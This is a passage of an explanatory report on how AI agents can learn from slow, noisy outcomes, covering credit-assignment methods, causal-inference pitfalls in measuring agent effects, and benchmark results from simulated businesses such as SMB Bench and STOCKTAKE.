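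With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO completed 91.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with GRPO's 77.6%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it raised success from 66.1% to 73.8% and shortened the average episode from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. The extra scoring took only 8.3% of training time because the model was evaluating text it had already written. But GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, did about as well as HCAPO, with 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop.

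Step 3 is a questionable shortcut. In the original theory of hindsight credit, an action's weight is its probability given the outcome, divided by its probability without that knowledge. Suppose a routine thank-you email has a probability of 90% either way, while knowing that the customer signed raises the probability of an unusual discount from 10% to 40%. The original weights are 1 for the email and 4 for the discount. If these were the only two actions, HCAPO would instead divide both hindsight probabilities by their average of 65%, giving 1.4 for the email and 0.6 for the discount, so the routine email would get the extra credit. Step 5 would protect the discount from a penalty, but it wouldn't correct the ranking.

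The hindsight scores also depend on what the model has already learned about the task. A model that has learned something false about selling could credit the wrong emails. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that small models may produce less precise scores.

### Matching contexts and using feedback along the way

*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO; Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) improved on GiGPO's comparisons by giving more weight to those between attempts with similar histories. In ALFWorld, two attempts may reach the same kitchen, one at the very start and the other after searching every drawer, so an action that is sensible in one may be wasteful in the other. Each step earns credit if its attempt ended better than comparable ones, and also if the agent's estimated position improved over the next two steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, weighting all comparisons equally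 lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop.

Huo and colleagues' method, EFCA, combines signals from three timescales. It gives a step +1 for an immediate response such as "You pick up" and −1 for "Nothing happens", and it penalises a run of recent steps without progress. The total, $C_t$, is used to multiply the return from the final outcome by $1 + \lambda C_t$, within fixed limits, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A developer has to write the lists of good and bad responses for each environment. If a failed attempt earns zero, its adjusted return is also zero, so the adjustment can't credit the good steps in that attempt.

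The table shows success rates for 7-billion-parameter models beside each paper's own GRPO result. For CCPO, it shows the better variant's result on each benchmark.

| Method | ALFWorld | GRPO | WebShop | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| CCPO | 97.4% | 82.0% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| EFCA | 96.0% | 83.3% | 78.9% | 75.0% |

All three methods beat GRPO, which is good evidence that step-level credit helps. But GRPO's score on WebShop differs by almost nine points between the papers, more than the new methods differ from one another, so the table can't show which method is best.

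Cursor used *targeted textual feedback* to train Composer 2.5, whose practice episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Cursor's example, the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so the training program inserts a short hint at that turn listing the available tools. The model gives the wrong tool a lower probability when it has the hint, and this hinted version serves as a "teacher". The program then trains the model without the hint to match the teacher's probabilities for that turn only. The final reward is still used to train the model on the whole episode.

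This technique puts the correction where the mistake happened, but something has to recognise the mistake first. That is easier when a call to a missing tool produces an error message than when an email puts off a customer, who may simply not reply. Cursor gave no figures for how much the technique contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement.

### No tests on outcomes that took days

None of these experiments used outcomes that took days to arrive. HCAPO, CCPO and EFCA learned from simulated tasks. CCPO and EFCA both limited ALFWorld episodes to 50 steps, while CCPO limited WebShop episodes to 15 steps and EFCA limited them to 30. Kim and colleagues used puzzles and simulated web navigation, and Luan and colleagues used simulations and coding benchmarks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes reinforcement learning for Composer 2.5 in a simulated version of Cursor's coding tool.

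The formulas don't depend on calendar time, so a company could apply HCAPO's scoring to a sale that took six months. But HCAPO, CCPO and EFCA, like GRPO, compare several attempts at the same task, and a company can't repeat a sale with the same customer under the same conditions. It could group similar customers instead, but differences in results might come from the customers rather than the emails.

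## Separating the agent's effect from other causes

To learn whether the emails won a sale, the company needs to compare it with something it never sees. The *causal effect* of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If $Y_i(1)$ is customer $i$'s outcome with the action and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome without it, the effect is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

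*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) describes measuring an advertisement's effect as comparing two worlds that are identical except that the customer sees the advertisement in only one. Nobody can observe the same customer in both worlds, and the outcome in the unobserved one is called the *counterfactual*.

The company can't replay a sale or a negotiation to find out, because a customer who has read the first email can't unread it.

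Simulated businesses can be replayed, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came close to doing this with real goods. Agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel copies of one market, and the employees then carried out the deals from one copy. In two of the copies, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. For items that Opus sold in one copy and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic could run copies of the market because AI agents bargained for both the buyers and the sellers.

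With human customers, the company can only estimate an average effect by comparing groups. Let $W = 1$ for customers who got a demonstration and $W = 0$ for the rest. The difference between their signing rates has two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W=1]}_{\text{effect of the demonstration}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid W=1] - E[Y(0) \mid W=0]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

Suppose 12% of customers signed after a demonstration, compared with 4% of those who didn't get one. If the agent offered demonstrations to keen customers, and 9% of them would have signed anyway, the demonstrations added three percentage points. The other five points of the gap came from the agent's choice of customers.

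### Confounders in merges, sales and research

The repository is a confounder when agents are judged by whether their code changes are merged. Russo estimated that differences between repositories account for about a quarter of the variation in the tendency of agents' pull requests to be rejected, after the same adjustments as for waiting times. Only 8.3% of the repositories with more than 100 stars received pull requests from two or more of the five agents, so comparing two agents' merge rates largely means comparing different repositories.

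Merge decisions also depend on who reviews the change. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) reports that the strongest influence on a merge decision is whether the same person submitted and merged the change. In Russo's comparison, owners or members of the repository launched 43.8% of the agents' pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. An agent that is popular with maintainers could therefore have a high merge rate partly because its users can approve their own requests. But the launcher's role explained only about a tenth of the differences in rejection between repositories.

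Task difficulty can change the ranking of agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed pull requests that had drawn a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Overall, they accepted 77.9% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but for changes to tests they accepted 59.6% of Codex's and 64.7% of Devin's. After correction for the number of comparisons, Devin's lead on tests wasn't statistically significant, while Codex's lead on bug fixes was. Devin's record also began almost five months earlier and its acceptance rate rose over time, so restricting the comparison to the eleven weeks that all five agents shared cut Codex's overall lead from about 16 percentage points to 12.

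In sales, the quality of the leads (possible customers) can reverse a result. Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent in September, when trade fairs bring in many referrals.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leads that are referrals | 20% | 60% |
| Signing rate, referrals | 6% | 5% |
| Signing rate, cold leads | 1% | 0.8% |
| Overall signing rate | 2% | 3.3% |

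The new version does worse with both kinds of customer, yet its overall rate is 66% higher. A training program that rewarded each version by its overall rate would favor the worse version.

A higher sale price can also come from something other than how the agent bargained. In Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the effect of the aggressive instructions was no longer statistically significant.

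Research results have confounders even when an experiment runs entirely on a computer. Suppose an AI agent proposes changes to the way a company trains models. The *random seed*, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, affects a trained model's score. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, an agent that tries twenty useless changes, runs each once and keeps the best will typically appear to gain about 1.9 points. Running more copies of the agent in parallel would make this worse, because the best of a thousand useless changes looks better than the best of twenty. Running the winning change again with new seeds removes this bias.

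The new method may also get more compute or more careful tuning than the old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Many of the speedups that earlier papers claimed over AdamW, the usual choice, came from insufficient tuning of AdamW. Rankings often changed during a run, so researchers who stopped early could pick the wrong optimiser. The speedups from the best alternatives were modest and shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

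A real gain in a small model can nearly vanish in a larger one. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training with smaller random weights lowered the loss (prediction error) by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. An agent rewarded for the small-model result would get far too much credit for its effect on the larger model. The researchers found that two parts of the model's design were masking the benefit, and changing them restored it.

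*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic, and argues that with rigorous tuning, the regular relationship between size and performance holds even for tiny models. It recommends finding the best method at small scale, then scaling it up and treating any break in the expected pattern as a sign of a problem. The optimiser comparison supports the advice about tuning, but it is also a reason to measure a gain at several sizes before rewarding it.

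### Randomising policy versions

Random assignment removes the need to list every confounder. If a coin toss decides which version of the agent serves a customer, the two groups have the same mix of referrals, budgets and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

1. Choose the unit to randomise. For sales this should be the customer rather than the email, because a discount in one email affects how the customer reads the next. If colleagues at a firm compare offers, the unit should be the firm.
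2. Assign each unit at random when the lead arrives, before the agent or a salesperson has looked at it, and record the assignment.
3. Keep a *holdout*, a random group of customers who stay with a fixed older version.
4. Choose the outcome and the analysis window in advance, such as a signature within 180 days of assignment.
5. Compare everyone assigned to each version, including customers the agent never managed to reach.

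A test of this week's version against last week's measures only one week's progress, and small errors can add up over fifty such tests. Comparing the current version with the holdout measures the total improvement directly. A rival's price rise affects both groups, so it doesn't get mistaken for learning.

The holdout should get whatever service it would have had without the new agent. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues describe, each person in the control group saw the advertisement that would have won the slot without the tested campaign. For the software company, the equivalent might be last year's agent or a human salesperson. Sending the holdout no emails would instead measure the value of having any salesperson.

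Daily updates make it harder to assign customers to versions of the model, because about 180 versions would each handle part of a six-month sale. The company can keep each customer with one version until the sale ends, but it then has to run old versions for months. It can instead compare customers served by the continually updated agent with customers served by a frozen one, which measures the value of the learning process but not of any particular update.

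Fixing the window prevents the common mistake of stopping a test as soon as it shows a significant difference. If the company did this while checking ten times, its chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 19%. It would also tend to stop when deals that closed quickly happened to favour one version. Every customer, including the last to arrive, needs the same 180 days.

Comparing everyone assigned is important because customers who answer the agent are probably keener than those who don't. Suppose 1.2% of customers assigned to the new version sign, compared with 0.8% of the control group, and the agent reaches only half of those assigned to it. If the assignment can affect a customer only through contact with the agent, the effect on the customers it reached is

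$$\frac{1.2\% - 0.8\%}{0.5} = 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Comparing the customers it reached with those it didn't would bring the difference in keenness back in.

### How many customers a test needs

Randomising removes bias but leaves noise, and the noise is often large enough to lengthen the learning cycle. If each group has $N$ customers, the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true difference is $\delta$, the expected test statistic is

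$$t = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

A test needs $t \approx 2.8$ to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, so solving for $N$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose 2% of leads become customers and the company wants to detect a 5% relative improvement, from 2% to 2.1%. Then $\delta = 0.001$ and each group needs $16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 / 0.001^2 = 313{,}600$ leads. The table shows how long it would take to find enough leads for both groups.

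| Relative improvement | Leads per group | Time at 10,000 leads a day | Time at 100 leads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 313,600 | 63 days | 17 years |
| 10% | 78,400 | 16 days | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 19,600 | 4 days | 13 months |
| 50% | 3,136 | under a day | 63 days |

At 10,000 leads a day, enrolling enough leads for the test takes 63 days, and waiting for the last of them to sign or drop out takes another six months, so a round takes about eight months instead of six. A small company with 100 leads a day could detect only large improvements soon enough to be useful.

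A 10% holdout loses fewer sales than a 50% control group, but it makes the test less precise. To reach the same precision, the company needs about 2.8 times as many leads in total, which would take 174 days instead of 63.

The company needs a test of this size to find out whether training is helping, but it doesn't have to run one for every update, because training can make progress by averaging over many noisy steps. It can reduce the noise in the test by adjusting for what it knew about each customer beforehand. If past purchases and company size explain 30% of the variance in the outcome, each group needs about 220,000 leads instead of 313,600.

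The grouping of pull requests by repository also affects how many a test needs. In Russo's main model, the log resolution times of two agent pull requests in the same repository have a correlation of about 0.39. If a developer assigned whole repositories to one version or the other, with ten requests per repository, the test would need about 4.5 times as many requests as it would if the requests were independent. Using both versions in every repository would remove the differences between repositories from the comparison, as long as one version's requests didn't affect the other's.

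Revenue is even noisier than signatures. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The standard deviation of sales per person was typically about ten times the mean. With that much variation, detecting a 5% increase in revenue takes about 640,000 people per group, roughly twice as many as in the signature example.

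Their representative campaign cost $0.14 per person, and the average person spent $7 at the retailer, with a standard deviation of $75. If half of each sale was profit, a 25% return on the advertising required $0.35 of extra sales per person. An experiment with two million people would probably detect an effect of that size, but one with 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time.

The median standard error on the return on investment was 26.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval was about 100 points wide. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median campaign would have had to be nine times larger to do so. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concludes that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks.

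An AI agent that sends cheap emails to millions of people would face much the same problem. An agent that spends months on a few large contracts might have a much bigger effect on each, but it would have far fewer cases to learn from. The results therefore suggest that small improvements are hard to detect from sales, but they don't rule out learning from sales when one policy is much better than another.

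### When the company can't randomise

Sometimes the company has only records of what its agent or its staff chose to do. Several methods can estimate effects from such records, but each relies on an assumption that the company can't fully check using the data.

| Method | How the company might use it | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Compare signing rates before and after a release | Nothing else that affects sales changed |
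| Matching or statistical adjustment | Compare similar customers who did and didn't get a demonstration | No unrecorded factor affects both the choice and the outcome (*unconfoundedness*), and every kind of customer had some chance of either treatment (*overlap*) |
| Difference in differences | Release the new version to schools only, and subtract the change in hospitals' signing rate from the change in schools' | Both rates would have changed by the same amount without the release |
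| Instrumental variable | Use a random server fault that delayed some replies to estimate the effect of slow replies | The fault affected sales only by delaying replies (the *exclusion restriction*) |

For example, if the schools' rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6% while the hospitals' rate rises from 1.5% to 1.8%, difference in differences attributes 0.3 percentage points to the new version. If schools also got their annual budgets that month, the estimate is wrong.

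The best evidence on how adjustment performs comes from advertising, where researchers can compare its estimates with the results of randomised experiments. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 Facebook experiments with a median size of about 7.3 million people. They set aside the randomised control groups and tried to recover the effects by comparing people who had seen an advertisement with people who hadn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user.

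They tested two methods. *Propensity score matching* estimates each person's chance of seeing the advertisement and compares people with similar chances. *Double machine learning* also predicts the outcome, then combines the two predictions so that errors in either affect the result less. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement increased the outcome.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
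|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median effect on late outcomes almost fivefold. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), an earlier study of 15 experiments, found similar errors. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three across all the methods.

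Gordon and colleagues think the main problem was incomplete data. Facebook uses an auction to choose which advertisement to show, based on detailed information about the user at that moment, and doesn't keep all of that information. So two people with identical records may have been quite different in the information used in the auction.

Existing differences between the groups being compared distort an estimate more when the effect is small. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the people who see it already had a "10% higher" chance of buying, that difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect. This is correct only if 10% means ten percentage points, which is more than the "very modest" targeting they describe. If the starting chance were 1%, a relative increase of 10% would be six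 times the advertisement's effect, which is still enough to ruin the estimate.

A developer of AI agents can isolate the effect of its agent's choices better than Facebook's advertisers can isolate the effect of their ads, because it controls how the choices are made. When a language model picks an action by random sampling, two customers with identical histories may get different offers by chance. If the company stores everything the model saw, importance weighting can use these chance differences to give an unbiased comparison of the actions the policy tries. Training on a policy's own sampled actions is therefore safer than training on records of human sales. But weighting can't correct a comparison between versions that served different customers in different months.

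### Copies that affect one another's results

All of these methods, including randomised tests, normally assume that one customer's treatment doesn't affect another customer's outcome. When it does, this is called *interference*, and an agent with many copies can easily cause it.

Suppose 1,000 firms will each buy one licence from a company, and two copies of the company's sales agent contact every firm. When both copies use the old policy, each wins 500 sales. The company then gives one copy a new policy, which wins 600 sales and leaves 400 for the other. The new policy wins 50% more sales than the old one in this test, but only by taking sales from the other copy. If both copies switch to the new policy, they will still sell 1,000 licences between them.

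When an online marketplace tests a change on some of its users, the change can also affect the others. If a new feature helps one group of customers book rooms, fewer rooms remain for the control group, so the difference in bookings between the groups exaggerates the feature's benefit. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) describes Blake and Coey's study of marketing emails on eBay, in which they concluded that ignoring this interference exaggerated the emails' effect about twofold.

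Coding agents compete for reviewers' time, so a version that submits twice as many changes might get more of them merged while delaying everyone else's. Russo looked for signs that agents interfere with each other and found merge conflicts in 30.8% of pull requests in repositories with several agents, compared with 31.2% in repositories with one. This is mildly reassuring, but Russo counted agent products, so a repository counted as having one agent could have many copies of it running.

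An agent can also change the market in which the company measures it. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a buyer using Haiku, the weaker model, but $18.63 when both sides used Opus. A company that tested a new negotiating policy against weak opponents would overestimate what the policy could earn once buyers had better agents too.

One remedy is to randomise whole markets, so that every copy in a region uses the same policy, but this leaves fewer independent units. If the company divided its 627,200 leads among 40 regions, a correlation of just 0.001 between leads in the same region would mean they provided only as much information as about 37,600 independent leads. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) describes the same trade-off for platforms, where designs that reduce bias can increase variance.

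*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) proposes randomising both sides of a market, such as guests and rooms. In each guest-room pair, both, neither or only one may then be treated. The pairs with only one treated side help to show how much business the treatment shifted from some guests or rooms to others. In the paper's model, suitable versions of the design are unbiased when either guests or rooms are very scarce, and have fairly low bias in between.

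*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) uses the same design but compares the fully treated pairs with the fully untreated ones, then uses the mixed pairs to correct for interference. The paper proves that for small effects, the new estimate is too low on average while an earlier one is too high. A platform could use the two estimates as a rough range for the true effect, allowing for noise.

### When more experience repeats the same error

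Pooled experience, the combined outcomes from many copies, reduces random error but not bias. If a comparison has a bias of $b$ and $n$ independent customers in each group, its expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}$$

Suppose the new version of the sales agent raises the signing rate by 0.1 percentage points, but it also gets slightly better leads, which add another 0.2. With 10,000 customers per group, the company would typically estimate an improvement of 0.3 points, give or take 0.4, and would rightly be unsure whether the new version helped. With a million per group, the margin would shrink to 0.04 but the estimate would still be about 0.3, so the company would be confident in a figure three times the new version's true effect.

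Pooling results from many copies of an agent averages out the effects of causes that vary independently between copies, such as one customer's change of manager. It doesn't help when the same cause affects every copy. For example, if a lead-scoring program sends the best prospects to the newest version of the agent, all copies of that version will look better than they are.

A shared error in the reward has the same effect. Cursor left failed tool calls out of Composer's training data for every user's session. More sessions would have given Jackson and colleagues a more precise gradient, but it would still have pointed towards invalid calls.

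More copies of the agent also cannot average out a condition that they all face at once, such as the rival's price rise in March. If the agent had offered its discounts to a random half of customers that month, that month's sales alone could have separated the effect of the discounts from that of the price rise.

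## Testing whether agents act on delayed consequences

An agent can start learning from an outcome as soon as it arrives, through notes and context, without waiting for a weight update. The sales agent can read its records, write a note that the March discounts brought in no extra customers, and send different emails the next morning. But it has to notice the outcome, connect it to something it did weeks earlier, and then act on its own note.

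Simulated businesses are a good place to test this, because the designer chooses the delays and knows what really caused each outcome.

### A wholesaler that loses its customers slowly

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduced SMB Bench, in which a language model buys fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and six regular accounts (restaurants and caterers). Each morning, the model starts a new conversation with a status report and its own notes. It can query the business records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders before the simulator runs the rest of the day.

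Running out of stock does damage that the buyer can't see at the time. Sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought if the item had been in stock, so demand looks lower than it is. An account that receives less than it ordered may order less in later weeks, and after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the buyer can lose two-thirds of that account's business. The buyer can protect accounts with *shortfall cover*, which automatically buys missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. This keeps the account but uses cash the buyer needs for future stock.

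Each of the six businesses runs under three conditions: a normal quarter, a customer-loss quarter and a supplier-shock quarter. Accounts react to shortfalls in all but the normal quarter. In the supplier-shock quarter, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. On the first morning, the buyer sees the same information in all three conditions, so it can only adapt to evidence that arrives later.

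Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 tasks three times, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a score. Bansal and colleagues compared the models with a fixed buying rule that orders enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer. The table shows average profit per quarter for the rule and six of the models.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Changed (customer loss or supplier shock) |
|---|---|---|---|
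| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only the top three models beat the rule on average, and none did so in every run. All of them trailed a scripted expert that earned $10,795 by following wholesalers' usual practices, including covering every account from the first day. A solver with access to future data earned $16,923.

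Claude Opus 5.5 was only $650 behind the rule in normal quarters but almost $8,000 behind in changed ones. The rule doesn't learn anything during the quarter either. Its advantage probably comes from buying more, since all nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail bought 5% to 42% less produce. Buying more makes shortages rarer, so the rule has less damage to discover. Profit alone is a poor measure of learning because a sensible starting policy can beat an agent that adapts.

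### Simple rules in other simulated businesses

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million each to run a simulated software company for 500 days. Spending on research or advertising costs money immediately, but its effects on revenue and reputation can take weeks to appear. Only three models finished above $1 million in the best of their three runs: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190.

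A rule with fixed prices and a few target customer groups finished with $15.8 million. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator over the same 500 days. The models had no such practice, so the rule's result is a demanding standard for an agent on its first attempt. Delay also can't explain all of the models' poor results. In a 50-day version, none of the models tested finished above its starting cash, though a short run also leaves less time for investments to pay off.

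In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 vending machines and pays for every restocking visit, four of five models did worse than a rule-based inventory policy.

Models have improved at the oldest of these tests. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they ran a simulated vending machine, and their performance often deteriorated over time even though each step was simple. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark. The score is only the final bank balance, so it doesn't show whether an agent learned from late deliveries or ordered early all along.

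### From diagnosis to action

SMB Bench can separate them because it also examined what the models wrote in their notes and what they bought afterwards. In 136 cases, a model had recorded a numerical forecast of demand for a product, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60% of the forecast. GPT-6 Astra, for example, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, but it kept ordering too little and had none on nine of the next ten days.

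Customer loss is a harder test because the evidence takes weeks to build up. In the detailed study of nine models, 323 quarters had accounts that reacted to shortfalls. Agents connected falling orders to their own failed deliveries in 69 of those quarters (21.4%). They also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing down the connection in only 12 (3.7%). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs and never acted within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on Day 33 and turned on cover on Day 71.

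These percentages somewhat understate the models' performance, because the 323 quarters include some in which the agent had already protected its customers. By Day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had covered every account and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of account products, so neither had much left to change.

The matched quarters allow a fairer test, because an agent that responds to customer loss should increase its use of cover more when customers react than when they don't. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its use of cover by 13 percentage points between Day 14 and Day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in the normal quarters, so its increase isn't evidence that it learned from customer loss. None of the nine models showed a clearly larger rise in the customer-loss quarters than in the normal ones.

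Some individual runs did better. In one Gemini 4 Argon run, the agent covered two accounts on Day 2 and left four exposed, which in effect gave it a control group. On Day 10, it saw that the exposed accounts had roughly halved their orders while the covered ones had not, and it covered the remaining four that morning.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, measured the gap between diagnosis and action more directly. Their agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks while demand, ports, suppliers and other hidden conditions change. It has to write down what it believes each week before it can order. To find out how much a correct belief was worth, they built a reference policy that sees the same weekly data, updates the probability of each hidden problem by Bayes' rule and picks the cheapest of several actions. If $C$ is total cost, an agent's score is

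$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

so an agent that does no better than a rule that ignores all warning signs scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. The reference does have one advantage, which is that it knows the true probabilities while the agent gets only a description in words.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill |
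|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models were almost equally good at spotting supply disruptions, usually within a week, but two of them would have saved money by ignoring them. Some mistakes left a model with too little stock and others with too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified a port blockage but still counted on 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind it. It stopped ordering by sea even though its shelves were empty, and ended the run with four straight weeks out of stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight, a four-week price lock and far too much stock, and was still paying for them after the canal reopened.

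Detection rates are 84–88% in STOCKTAKE and 21.4% in SMB Bench, but this gap doesn't establish that models notice outside problems far more easily than problems they caused. STOCKTAKE's instructions describe the possible problems and require a diagnosis every week, while SMB Bench leaves the buyer to work out that customers might react. The agent in STOCKTAKE also can't influence the hidden conditions, so it never has to trace a problem back to its own decisions.

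### What the agent carries forward

An agent can only act on an old decision if some record of it survives. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested different kinds of memory on sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting every task afresh. If $r_{\text{exp}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average scores and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible, the gain from experience is

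$$g = \frac{r_{\text{exp}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

The best systems had a gain of about 25%, equivalent to scoring 40 out of 100 when starting afresh and 55 with experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 25.4% by keeping the whole history in its context, but 18.2% when it had to maintain a notepad. GPT-5.4 reached 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with a notepad, although it did as well as with the full history when a system automatically retrieved relevant memories. Agents often held on to early beliefs that later feedback contradicted. In the disease studies they learned almost nothing, apparently because confounders misled them.

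The feedback in these tasks usually comes quickly, so the results probably overstate how well the systems would do if outcomes took weeks. Keeping the full history gets harder as a job gets longer. SMB Bench clears the conversation every day and CEO-Bench clears it every week, leaving only what the agent wrote down. Their scores therefore depend on note-keeping as well as judgement. In 15 of its 54 SMB Bench runs, Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days without saving a note, mainly because it kept trying to save more text at once than the system allowed.

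### Replaying the same morning

SMB Bench can restore any earlier morning exactly, with the same stock, cash and customer history, and the same random events still to come. Someone can then change a decision and rerun the quarter. The two runs give the outcomes with and without the change, $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$, so the comparison needs no control group and has no confounders.

Bansal and colleagues used this to check whether the models' unused advice was good. They took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more after a shortage. The models had raised their orders in only eight of these cases. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the extra orders placed, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the advice was right, at least under the simulator's rules.

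They also used replay to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Each round of practice worked as follows.

1. They picked a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 from another model's recorded run, and restored it.
2. Qwen played the rest of the quarter four times from that morning.
3. Each continuation scored 1 if it finished properly with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training gave continuation $i$ a credit of $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\bar{R}$, where $R_i$ is its score and $\bar{R}$ is the average of the four. If all four scored the same, they had no effect.

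In one example, which starts on the morning of Day 60, the recorded run went on to lose $3,632 over the quarter. Two of the four continuations lost less than the recorded run, and each got +1. The other two lost about $100 more than it did, one after switching off cover and the other after running out of cash, and each got −1. If only one of the four had succeeded, that one would have got +3.

The pass-or-fail score leaves out the size of the profit, but dollar rewards caused a worse problem. A crashed run counted as a loss of about $65,000. If one of four continuations crashed and the rest each finished $45,000 higher, each survivor was credited with $15,000 over the average of the other three, even if it had traded badly. Over four updates from the same mornings, the share of runs that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% for the pass-or-fail method.

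Bansal and colleagues kept a sixth business out of training and tested the model on it for 12 quarters before training and 12 after, using the same instructions both times.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter that it withdrew cover | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

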